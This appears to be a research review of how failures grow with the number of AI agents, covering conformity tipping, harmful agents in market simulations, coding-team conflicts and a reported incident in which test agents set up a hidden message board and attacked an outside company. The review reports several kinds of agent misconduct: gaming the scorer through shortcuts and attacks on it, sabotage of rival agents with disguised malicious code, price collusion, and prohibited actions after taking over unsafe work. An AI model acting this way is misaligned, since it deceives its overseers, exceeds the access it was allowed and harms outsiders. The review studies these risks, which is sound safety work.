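In the naming game, agents learn about the population one partner at a time. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), each agent sees everyone else's opinion at once. In the main experiments, 50 copies of a model each hold one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one randomly chosen agent reads the others' opinions and states which of the two it supports. The agents have no memory and earn no reward. De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political.

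Let m be the number of agents holding A minus the number holding B, divided by N. It is 0 for an even split, 1 if everyone holds A and −1 if everyone holds B. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent chooses A fits the formula

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The bias, h, is positive if the model leans towards A, and it works as though the agent saw a majority for A larger by h than the real one.

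Take β = 2 and h = 0.2. When the others are evenly split, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. When 90% of them hold B, it chooses A only 8% of the time. The population stops changing, on average, when

m = tanh[β(m + h)],

and with these numbers the equation has two stable solutions. In one of them 99% of agents hold A, and in the other 94% hold B, even though every agent leans towards A. Between them lies a tipping point at which about 72% hold B. If a larger share than that starts out with B, the population moves to the second state and stays there.

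Such a trap exists only if β is above 1 and the size of the bias is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3, so the more closely agents follow the majority, the stronger the leanings it can override. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. These are small models from 2025, and the latter two ran with little or no reasoning before they answered.

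De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents, which never change their opinion, and later removed them. On one opinion pair, 35 stubborn agents switched a population of 50 Gemma agents to the other opinion, and the population kept that opinion after the stubborn agents were removed. This persistence, called hysteresis, means that a short attack can do lasting damage. On a question about renewable energy, however, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect.

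None of these formulas contains N, so the number of stubborn agents needed to tip the population from A to B grows linearly with the number of ordinary agents. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, it takes about 40 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones, which is about 20 for 50 ordinary agents and 400 for 1,000.

Population size can still matter if it changes how agents respond. De Marzo and colleagues tested this for three models and three opinion pairs by showing agents lists from populations of 20 to 500. The shape of the response stayed the same. As the lists grew, the majority force stayed level or rose slightly, while the bias tended to shrink. If the bias in the example fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the number of stubborn agents needed to tip the population would drop from 40 per 100 to 28. Larger populations may therefore be somewhat easier to tip relative to their size, but the effect is weak, and tipping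 them still takes many more stubborn agents in total.

Chance has less effect on large populations. If agents in the example start with random opinions, the probability that they start beyond the tipping point is about 5% for 10 agents and 0.1% for 50. But a large population that ends up in the wrong state stays there longer than a small one would, as in Glance and Huberman's model of cooperation.

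### A critical size that better reading removes

An earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and García found something closer to a true critical number of agents. A population without a strong bias can agree only if β is above 1, and in some models β fell as the list of opinions grew. For Llama 3 70B, β dropped below 1 at about 50 agents, so larger populations never reached a consensus.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured this limit again with six models. The limit was about 900 agents for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model had no limit. All six recognised a 75% majority in a list of any length, but the three older models became worse at spotting a slight majority as the list grew longer. When the prompt stated how many agents held each opinion, GPT-4o's limit disappeared.

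This critical size therefore came from the models misreading, and newer models or a better prompt can remove it. Removing it also has a drawback, because a population that can agree can get stuck on a bad opinion. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) reports a related result for groups that debate whether a statement is true. Each message counts for less as an agent's inbox fills up, and the point at which the group switches between truth and error depends on how many sources each member reads, which need not grow with the population.

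### Harmful agents in a simulated market

*WolfSociety* provides the clearest evidence that larger societies are more fragile. Its societies have 100 to 2,000 agents, which exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 simulated days. Most are ordinary investors of five types, ranging from cautious to crowd-following. The rest are harmful agents that spread misleading messages about an asset to profit from those who believe them.

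A society collapses if, on any one day, harmful messages have spread widely and the market is also in serious trouble. The simulation scores the spread of the messages, the distortion of the price and the stress on liquidity (how hard it has become to trade without moving the price) by dividing them by cutoffs of 0.55, 0.21 and 0.85, respectively. The day's severity is the message score or the higher of the two market scores, whichever is lower, and a severity of 1 or more counts as collapse. For example, if the message score is 1.2 but the higher market score is 0.7, the severity is 0.7 and the society doesn't collapse that day. The cutoffs apply only within the simulation and don't correspond to any real financial standard.

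At every size, collapse was rare when few agents were harmful, but it became common within a narrow range as the share of harmful agents rose. The table shows the share at which half of the runs collapsed.

| Society size (N) | Harmful share at 50% collapse | Harmful agents at 50% collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7 |
| 200 | 3.6% | 7.2 |
| 300 | 3.7% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 3.4% | 17.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 30.0 |
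| 2,000 | 2.2% | 44.0 |

The share of harmful agents needed to cause collapse falls roughly as N^(−0.222), where N is the number of agents in the society, so the number of harmful agents needed grows roughly as N^0.778. In a society ten times as large, the share needed is about 40% smaller, but the number needed is about six times as large.

This can turn a safe mixture of agents into a dangerous one. Scaling from the measured 4.7% at 100 agents, the boundary in a society of N agents is

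4.7% × (N/100)^(−0.222),

which falls to 3% near N = 750. A society in which 3% of agents are always harmful is below the boundary at 100 agents, where it has 3 harmful agents and collapse takes about 5. At 2,000 agents it has 60 and collapse takes only 44. The measurements themselves put the crossing at 1,000 agents, since the formula only approximates them. Either way, a test on 100 agents would be too optimistic about a society of 2,000 with the same mixture.

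Keeping the number of harmful agents constant reverses the conclusion. With twelve harmful agents, the chance of collapse is above even among 100 agents, about even among 300 and below even among 500. In a separate set of runs with 1 to 12 harmful agents, the severity of the worst day fell roughly as N^(−0.784), where N is the total number of agents. The worst day was therefore about 84% less severe in a society ten times as large with the same number of harmful agents. Damage also fell with N whether the market's total liquidity stayed fixed, grew with the square root of N or grew in proportion to N.

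The two results are compatible because severity also rises with the number of harmful agents, K, growing as K^1.575 in the main runs. If K grows in proportion to N, the two effects combine to N^0.791, so the worst day in a society ten times as large is about six times as severe. In the runs that varied liquidity, the corresponding increase was only 1.6- to 1.9-fold. Both sets of runs suggest that severity rises with N, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

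The relevant result depends on where the harmful agents come from. An attacker who can afford only a dozen agents is less dangerous to a larger society, but a larger society is at more risk if a fault or an incentive makes a fixed share of all agents harmful.

### Reach matters more than conformity

Further runs with 300 and 1,000 agents help explain what drives collapse. Doubling the average number of contacts per agent lowered the boundary by 1.7 percentage points. Making agents conform more closely to what they heard changed individual decisions a lot but barely moved the boundary. When harmful messages could travel only one step from their source, the chance of collapse stayed below 50% at every share tested. Hiding from agents how the market reacted to the harmful trades made almost no difference.

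The message score alone gives the same boundary as it does with the market scores included, so in practice the boundary mostly measures how easily messages spread. The paper also reports a simple threshold cascade of the kind Watts studied, run on the same society sizes. There, the share of agents needed to start a large cascade fell even faster, from 1.5% at 100 agents to 0.2% at 2,000.

It is less clear why larger societies need a smaller harmful share. Agents have about eight contacts on average at every size, so the average can't explain this. One possible explanation is that the best-connected agents gain contacts as this type of network grows, which would help messages spread, but the study doesn't test this.

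There are also good reasons not to rely heavily on the exponent. A language model controls at most 5 agents in a society of 100 and at most 10 in a society of 2,000, and all the others follow fixed rules. Societies in which every agent followed fixed rules showed the same decline, so the result mainly reflects the rules and the network. Using five other language models also made little difference, which is unsurprising when they control so few agents.

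The exponent depends heavily on the two largest societies, whose boundaries are the least certain. Each combination of size and harmful share had only twelve runs. At 1,000 and 2,000 agents, the boundary is the highest share tested, so there are no results above it. Leaving out the society of 2,000 lowers the exponent from 0.222 to 0.176. Smaller sets of runs with up to 1,000 agents gave exponents between 0.16 and 0.19, with margins of error that include zero.

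The sharp rise in collapses also hasn't been shown to be a phase transition in the strict sense, which would have to get sharper as societies grow. The chance of collapse rose from 10% to 90% over a range of 2.4 percentage points at 100 agents, 1.3 at 200, 2.8 at 300 and 1.8 at 500. These ranges don't narrow steadily, and the grids for the larger societies stop too early to measure any narrowing.

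Other types of manipulation gave very different boundaries. When harmful agents had unusually many followers, collapse began once they made up somewhere between 0.3% and 1% of agents. When they faked orders, collapse began between 10% and 15%. When they faked trading volume, no society collapsed even with 12% harmful agents, and the highest severity was 0.083, far below the collapse threshold of 1.

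The critical share doesn't always fall as the population grows, either. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established word in the naming game. The critical share can rise or fall with N in smaller populations, but in large ones it settles at a constant value that depends on the words. Among DeepSeek agents, a committed 3% could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. Once the share is constant, adding agents in the same proportions no longer brings the population closer to tipping. The boundary in *WolfSociety* might also level off above 2,000 agents. Extending the formula to a million agents would put the boundary at 0.6%, but no run comes anywhere near that size.

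### Safeguards with limited reach

Warnings about bad behaviour also have to reach enough agents to work. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, simulated a population in which an agent that has been treated badly tells four randomly chosen others. As the population grew a hundredfold, the share of decisions in which an agent had heard a relevant warning fell from 75% to 1.3%. At the largest size, the warnings had almost no effect on behaviour. A record that every agent could see kept the share at about 93%.

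The largest society that gossip can protect is proportional to the number of agents each victim tells, multiplied by how long those agents remember it. A fixed number of audits in the public-goods game limits population size in the same way.

These simulations used fixed rules, but Wu and Xiao also ran a version in which a language model made the decisions. They scripted one agent to behave badly, to give the others something to report. In a population of 8, reports led to ten punishments. In a population of 64, agents made all 945 decisions without having received a report. The offender went unpunished because the agents hadn't heard about the misbehaviour, not because they had become more tolerant. This shows one way that the chance of unpunished misbehaviour can rise with N.

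The wording of a report can also determine whether population size affects the models' decisions. Models told that five participants had complained about a partner reacted in much the same way whether the stated population was 40 or 1,000. When the prompt also gave the percentage (12.5% or 0.5%), population size did affect their decisions.

### Hubs and the jump to platform scale

Agents can also lose touch with one another because a few of them dominate every conversation. *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) scored how evenly the members of a discussion take part in the wider network. The score is 1 when all members join equally many discussions and near 0 when one hub dominates.

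In experiments with language models, agents met in groups of five. The groups were random in one arrangement, while the other put the same agent in every group. The gap between the two arrangements' scores grew from 0.09 in populations of 8 to 0.28 in populations of 24 and 0.66 in populations of 100.

This growth is largely built into the design, because the hub has to join more discussions as the population grows, while every other agent still joins one per round. The score hardly depended on which of 22 models the agents used, but their behaviour differed widely between models. When Lu and colleagues had the agents discuss a proposed norm under the same conditions, with some models almost no agents ended up supporting it, and with others almost all did. The score therefore describes who can influence whom and doesn't count failures.

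Lu and colleagues did find an abrupt change in behaviour in a separate simulation, in which 100 rule-following agents played a public-goods game. Alongside the game, a norm spread through groups of three, and an agent could adopt it only if most of the others in its group already had. Support for the norm fell to 1.6% of agents when it started at 5%, but rose to 96.6% when it started at 15%. The tipping point was about 10% in groups of three and 15% in groups of five. When agents met in pairs and could adopt the norm from a single partner, it spread from 5% of the population to about 91%.

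That jump depends on the share of early supporters. Every run had 100 agents, so the simulation provides no evidence of a critical number of agents. If the norm were harmful, groups that wait for a majority would protect the society from a small minority, and the larger groups would protect it better.

Lu and colleagues connect these results to Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents with 1.6 million registered accounts. Participation is less even in its discussions than in face-to-face contacts at a human conference (scores of 0.41 and 0.69), and 93.5% of posts get no reply. They suggest that hubs become more dominant as populations of agents grow, but warn that their experiments don't prove it. Moltbook is four orders of magnitude larger than their population of 100 agents, and with data from only one platform, they can't tell whether its hubs come from the agents or from the way the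 site ranks and displays posts.

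## Agent teams sharing code, queues and tasks

Agents that work as a team usually have the same goal, so they have little reason to free-ride. Their failures come mostly from poor coordination, such as when two agents overwrite each other's work or no agent checks for mistakes before passing work on. *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts team failures into 14 types under three headings: faulty specifications, misalignment between agents and failures of verification. Studies normally count failed jobs, although some experiments count clashes between agents or wasted work instead.

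### What "error amplification" measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2-fold and teams with a central coordinator amplify them 4.4-fold. These figures look like strong evidence that failures multiply.

The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent design, three agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In the centralised design, a coordinating agent divides the task among three others and checks what they return. In the decentralised design, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid design has a coordinating agent but also lets the workers message each other directly. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, giving each design the same tools and total computing budget. The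 tasks included financial analysis, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft.

In the current version of the paper, the figures 17.2 and 4.4 estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the amount of text in the agents' logs. The paper also defines a ratio of failed tasks and reports values of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Single agents completed 46.6% of tasks on average, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, while centralised teams failed about as often as single agents did.

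The share of failed tasks could not have risen 17.2-fold, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the time and a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. If agents are as reliable in a team as alone, the union bound limits a team of three to three times the failure rate of one agent, or four times if the coordinator counts as a fourth. Both amplification figures exceed this bound.

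Amplification also had no significant relationship with success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams (p = 0.658). Its effect seemed to depend on how well a single agent handled the task (p = 0.022), but this result was no longer significant after a correction for testing 19 effects. The analysis uses the same amplification value for a design on every benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from those of other differences between the designs.

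The study does fit a growth law, but for work rather than failures. The number of turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, grows with the number of agents n as

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

The fit uses averages for designs with one to four agents. It gives 23.6 turns for three agents, but independent teams of three took 11.4 and debating teams of three took 26.1, so the number of turns also depends heavily on the design. Because the formula adds 0.5 to n, growth is slower than its exponent suggests. The formula gives 5.5 turns for one agent and, by extrapolation, 157 for ten. That is about a 29-fold increase, equivalent to an exponent of 1.46 on n alone.

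A smaller test varied the number of agents from one to nine. Teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine, while debating teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer than seven.

Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. On financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. On Minecraft planning, success fell from 56.8% for a single agent to between 17.0% and 34.6% for teams. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

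### Merging code

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers much larger teams. One experiment used 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In this task, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. A team running Claude Mythos Preview, with a shared forum for coordination, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (word fragments, the usual measure of a model's work). Separate agents assigned to fixed parts of the code found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas the separate agents searched, and inside those areas the two methods were about equally efficient.

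Coordination was much harder when agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents had to change the shared code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only once merged. With two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of requests merged fell steeply as teams grew. Teams of 80 opened 876 requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and left most of them unmerged, often because they conflicted.

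If each agent keeps submitting the same number of requests, a falling merge rate means that unmerged requests grow faster than the team. Suppose 50% of requests remain unmerged with 10 agents and 90% with 80. The team is then eight times as large but leaves about 14 times as many requests unmerged, which corresponds to a scaling exponent of about 1.3. Growth must slow towards linear as the unmerged share approaches 100%.

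Newer models mostly avoided the problem. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their requests, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace unsuited to human players, so a high merge rate doesn't mean the team succeeded.

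Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, directly measured how merge conflicts increase with the number of simulated agents rewriting the same file at the same time. In tests with 2 to 32 agents, n agents always produced n − 1 conflicts, as expected if the first change merges cleanly and every later one conflicts with code already there. Thirty-two agents form 496 pairs but caused only 31 conflicts, so growth is close to linear. Wasted lines of code grew in the same way, at about four per conflict.

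Warning agents that another agent was editing the file didn't help, because the warnings came too late. A planner that gave agents separate work in advance kept conflicts at zero for every team size. The simulated agents follow a script, so the conflict rate describes what happens when everyone edits one file, but it is weak evidence of how often real agents do so.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) states that conflicts grow combinatorially with the number of separate copies of the code. Possible overlaps may grow that fast, but Muku's simulation shows that actual conflicts can grow much more slowly. The first paper also describes a system that checks for conflicts whenever an agent writes to a file. Raising the system's limit from two coding agents to eight increased the average number at work from 2.0 to 6.4 and the total cost from $199 to $429, so the cost grew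 more slowly than the team.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a managing agent that gave several of its eight workers different functions in the same file, which made conflicts more likely. In this case, the number of agents per file seems to matter more than the size of the team.

Code can also merge without conflict and still be broken. In one of Muku's tests with real models, one agent changed an invoice field from dollars to cents while another wrote code that expected dollars. Without a plan, the combined program failed in all 15 runs with Claude Opus 4.8, and a vague warning made no difference. When the planner told the second agent about the change, all 15 runs succeeded. In further tests with sizes of 2, 4 and 8, no agent that relied on a changed field adapted to the change without the plan, so the number of broken parts grew in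 proportion to the number of those agents.

Larger teams don't always fail more often. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with one that could delegate to up to 20 others at once. On randomly chosen programming projects, the agent that could delegate passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the hidden tests, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost.

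Teams helped more on hard projects, but part of the benefit came from extra checking. On one project, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. The single agent's score rose to 75% when it was told to examine the original program's behaviour first. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% and the team scored only 2 points higher. In most of these runs, the extra agents mainly added cost but didn't make the program worse.

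Sometimes the agents' instructions are incompatible. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. The agents soon started sabotaging one another by locking accounts, killing rival processes and planting disguised malicious code. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Every run had three agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding more would make the conflict worse.

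### Identical choices

Copies of one model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half built either a compiler (a program that translates code) or software that renders images by tracing rays of light. Agents with similar projects also ran into similar problems. In a writing workshop, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

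Like other common causes, such uniformity mainly makes failures happen together. In Anthropic's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

Groups of agents that act alike are less likely to contain any defectors. If each of 64 agents has an independent 1% chance of defecting, there is a 47% chance that at least one will. If the agents always act alike, that chance falls to 1%, but any defection involves all 64. Acting alike is therefore safer when a single defection ruins the whole job, and more dangerous when the system can withstand a few defections but not 64.

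Agents that behave alike can also overload a shared queue. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited bandwidth and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested access 30 times a second and soon flooded the system. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

The number of requests is a poor measure of how failures grow with the number of agents, because it depends as much on the polling rate and the length of the run as on how many agents there are. A single program sending 30 requests a second reaches 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours, and 20 such programs reach that total in just over an hour.

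A fixed bandwidth could still create a critical number of agents, as in Schelling's harbour, unless agents make requests less often as more of them join. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on shared rules, but whether they would depends on the model and its instructions.

Uniform behaviour can also harm people outside the group. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they began to collude almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still colluded by matching the prices others posted on a public listings board to the penny.

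In experiments, human sellers rarely colluded in groups of four or more, although they chose quantities instead of prices. Anthropic's results suggest that software agents may collude in larger groups than people do, but they don't show whether collusion was weaker among eight sellers than among three.

### Agents with different information

Teams also fail when the facts they need are spread among their members. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, in which the facts known to everyone favoured the wrong option and facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

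Trusting other agents more would only partly solve the problem, because some of them may be wrong or dishonest. In another test, an agent chose between options using reports from four others, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

Neither test varied the number of agents, but *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) reports an experiment at NTT Research and Harvard University that did. Each agent sees only a small piece of a hidden flag and guesses the country. The agents then exchange guesses, in random pairs in the main version, and can revise their own. Accuracy is the share of agents that end up with the right country, averaged over many games.

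*Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's summary for NTT Research, describes a test of teams of 4 to 128 agents running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Accuracy was highest with 16 agents, levelled off at 32 and then declined. Shaw notes that the best size is specific to this task, model and way of communicating.

The type of failure changed as teams grew. Small teams more often agreed on the wrong country, which Pavlova and Tanaka count as happening when at least 85% of agents give the same wrong answer. Large teams more often split, meaning that no answer reached 85% and at least two answers each got 25% or more. In one example, a team of 4 agents lacked the evidence it needed, a team of 16 correctly agreed on France, and a team of 64 split between France and Peru.

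In their explanation, some pieces of the flag identify the right country, some point to a plausible rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with a clear piece mostly keep their first answer, while the others copy what they hear. If each agent has probability a of receiving a given kind of piece, the chance that nobody in a team of N receives one is (1 − a)^N.

Suppose 20% of the pieces of evidence point to the right country and 2% point to the rival. The table shows how often a team has evidence for only one answer or for both.

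| Agents (N) | Evidence only for the right answer | Evidence for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 4% |
| 16 | 71% | 27% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |
| 128 | 8% | 92% |

If a team has evidence only for the right answer, that answer eventually spreads to everyone. Small teams often have no clear evidence for the right answer. Large teams nearly always include agents with clear evidence for each answer, and neither side can persuade the other. This explains the splits but only part of the decline in accuracy. The model accounts for the rest only if agents with ambiguous evidence also lean towards the rival answer.

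Giving the same share of agents better evidence also helped large teams less than small ones. When Pavlova and Tanaka gave one in eight agents a highly informative piece of the flag, accuracy after ten rounds rose by about 40 percentage points in teams of 8 but only 17 in teams of 128.

Whether larger teams fail more again depends on the definition of failure. If each agent with the wrong answer counts as a failure, failures grow faster than the team beyond the best size, because the share of wrong agents rises. But if a failure is a team that agrees on the wrong answer, larger teams fail less often. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that a split team may be less dangerous than one that agrees on the wrong answer, because some agents still hold the belief that could correct the others.

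### Which experiments measure growth

These experiments mostly ran one team at a time, so they are evidence about group size, n, and not about population size, N.

| Experiment | Agents | What it shows about growth |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, main designs | 1–4 | Turns grow faster than the number of agents; no rate for failures |
| Muku, simulated file conflicts | 2–32 | Conflicts equal n − 1, which is nearly linear |
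| Anthropic, game building | 10–80 | The merged share falls steeply with older models; no fitted rate |
| Pavlova and Tanaka, team sizes | 4–128 | Accuracy rises, then falls; wrong consensus becomes rarer |
| Lyu and colleagues | 1, or a main agent with up to 20 others | Slightly fewer failed tests at a much higher cost |

Only Muku measures how fast failures grow with the number of agents, and the growth is close to linear even though every agent edits the same file. The game-building experiment comes closest to showing super-linear growth in real teams, because the share of unmerged requests rose as the teams grew. But the share rose mainly with two older models, and a team of 80 agents running a newer model could merge most of its work.

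## Deployed agents and the gap between them and the models

In an experiment, researchers can change the number of agents and keep everything else the same. In deployment, that number changes along with the models, the tasks and the people monitoring the agents, and companies rarely publish how many agents they run. The best-documented case is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, for which outside investigators published a timeline of each agent involved.

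### One incident, several failure rates

On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs to test its models' hacking skills, with fewer safeguards than in its products. Each run had one agent working on one task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them turned a shared service into a message board. Many of those agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

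Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI and mainly studied the week of the attack.

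More than 50 agents found the board within hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it, posting over 70,000 messages and files. METR's timeline gives start times for 684 agents that took part in the attack, although a summary field in the same file gives the total as 688. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

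These counts give very different failure rates. The 684 attackers are 57% of the agents that used the board, but at most 3.4% of all runs if there were 20,000 or more. The 57% covers only agents that had found one another. Counting only attacks on outside companies as failures gives a total of one.

We can't calculate a scaling exponent from these rates, because there was only one population, but the counts help locate where super-linear growth could come from. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. If OpenAI spread its runs evenly over the tasks, about 22% of agents had a task that its models had never solved. Doubling the number of runs would then roughly double the number of stuck agents, so any faster-than-linear growth would have to come from a later step, such as finding the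 board or joining the attack.

The board also changed the group size, n. OpenAI had planned for tens of thousands of agents in groups of one, but a shared service merged about 1,200 of them into a single group. An operator that counts only its total number of agents, N, would miss this change.

### A threshold that falls as the board grows

*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) models the decision to join the attack. Within hours, agents on the board had found a shortcut to the correct answers for their tasks. They believed OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they got the answers, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn more about the scorer.

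Let π be the probability that an agent gives to the existence of this check. In Graber's model, each agent responds to the state of the whole board, and attacking is worthwhile when

π(ψ + εaM) > (1 − π)η.

The left side is the expected benefit, which exists only if the scorer makes the check. ψ is the rate at which an attacker expects to get around the check for itself, a is the rate at which each attacker helps to find a method that works for everyone, M is the number of agents on the board, and ε is the weight an agent puts on the others' benefit. The right side is the risk. An attacker expects somebody to stop it at rate η, and it loses something by being stopped only if the scorer would otherwise have accepted its answer.

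Rearranging this gives a threshold. No agent attacks unless its belief in the check is above

η/(η + ψ + εaM),

where M is now the largest number of agents on the board at any time. Suppose η and ψ are both 1 and εa is 0.01. The threshold is 33% if the board peaks at 100 agents and 8% if it peaks at 1,000. An agent that is 20% sure of the check stays out of the attack on the smaller board and joins on the larger one, and the critical number for this agent is 300.

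Population size affects the threshold only because agents care about one another. If ε is 0, the threshold is 50% for a board of any size. In the public-goods games, concern for others could help large groups when a contribution was worth the same to each member. The same arithmetic applies here, but the joint project harms outsiders. The result also requires each attacker to remain as useful as the number of attackers grows. If agents on a board ten times as large mostly repeat one another's work, so that a is a tenth as large, the threshold doesn't change.

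### Discoveries fit the timing better

Graber then compared the model with METR's timeline. For 32 hours from the afternoon of 9 July, about 22% of the agents on the board were taking part at any given time. Over about the next 13 hours, the share rose to 92%.

The hourly figures suggest that a discovery caused this, rather than the number of agents reaching a critical level. At about 04:40 on 11 July, one agent made a discovery that greatly improved the prospects of the attack, and it became public on the board. Over the four hours from 05:00, the number of agents joining per hour rose from 8 to 38, then 74, then 100. Smaller bursts followed later discoveries. A critical number would produce a similar pattern, and the board was growing at the time, because a second wave of agents had started to arrive at about 22:00 on 10 July, just as the steady period ended.

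Graber compared each version of the model with six features of the record, such as the steady share before the rise and the total number of attackers. The original version, in which agents' decisions depend on one another, matched two features. A version without that dependence, in which agents hold different beliefs about the scorer and react to six public discoveries, matched five. Its error on the participation curve was about 0.02, compared with 0.055 for the original and 0.043 for a plain S-shaped curve.

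In the better version, each discovery doubles ψ, so the threshold falls from 91% before the first discovery to 13.5% after the sixth. Agents attack from the start if they are almost certain of the check and never attack if they strongly doubt it. The others join as the threshold falls, although some wait because they expect further discoveries. None of these thresholds depends on population size.

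The comparison favors this version because Graber gave it the times of the six discoveries. Versions that generated the discoveries themselves, at a rate that rose with the number of agents searching, fitted poorly. In the record, about a dozen agents made the breakthroughs, and several of them also coordinated the other agents.

The board's size could still matter, because a discovery by one agent is available to all the others. Suppose each agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a discovery that leads half the board to attack.

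| Agents on the board | Chance of a discovery | Expected attackers | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.5 | – |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 48 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3,160 | 1.8 |

The growth is nearly quadratic at first, as it is for a team whose job fails if there is a single error, even though no agent in this example attacks because another one did. Whether real boards behave like this depends on how the number of capable discoverers changes with the population, and one incident isn't enough to determine that.

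### Did the behaviour spread between agents?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues by contrast that the behaviour seems to have spread from agent to agent, because some reasoned that they should continue since their peers were doing it. OpenAI also reports that agents adopted goals from one another. But Anderson says it is not yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have needed little persuasion.

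The agents' written reasoning gives some support to both readings, since nearly all had a reason of their own and some were also responding to other agents. Graber cites METR's classification of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were carrying out another agent's assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers.

The two readings imply different scaling. If agents copy each other, the branching ratio R depends on how many agents see each act, and on a public board that number rises with the population. If they all respond to the same outside event, that event is a common cause, and the number of agents affected grows linearly. A discovery posted on a message board has features of both, because one agent produces it and every agent can then use it.

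An experiment at the technology company Tencent measured one step that contagion requires. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents 20 tasks in which they could take a prohibited action. Across four model set-ups, agents did so in 0–5% of normal runs and in 40–95% of runs where they took over work that another model had already begun unsafely. The rates after a takeover were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked directly for the same harm.

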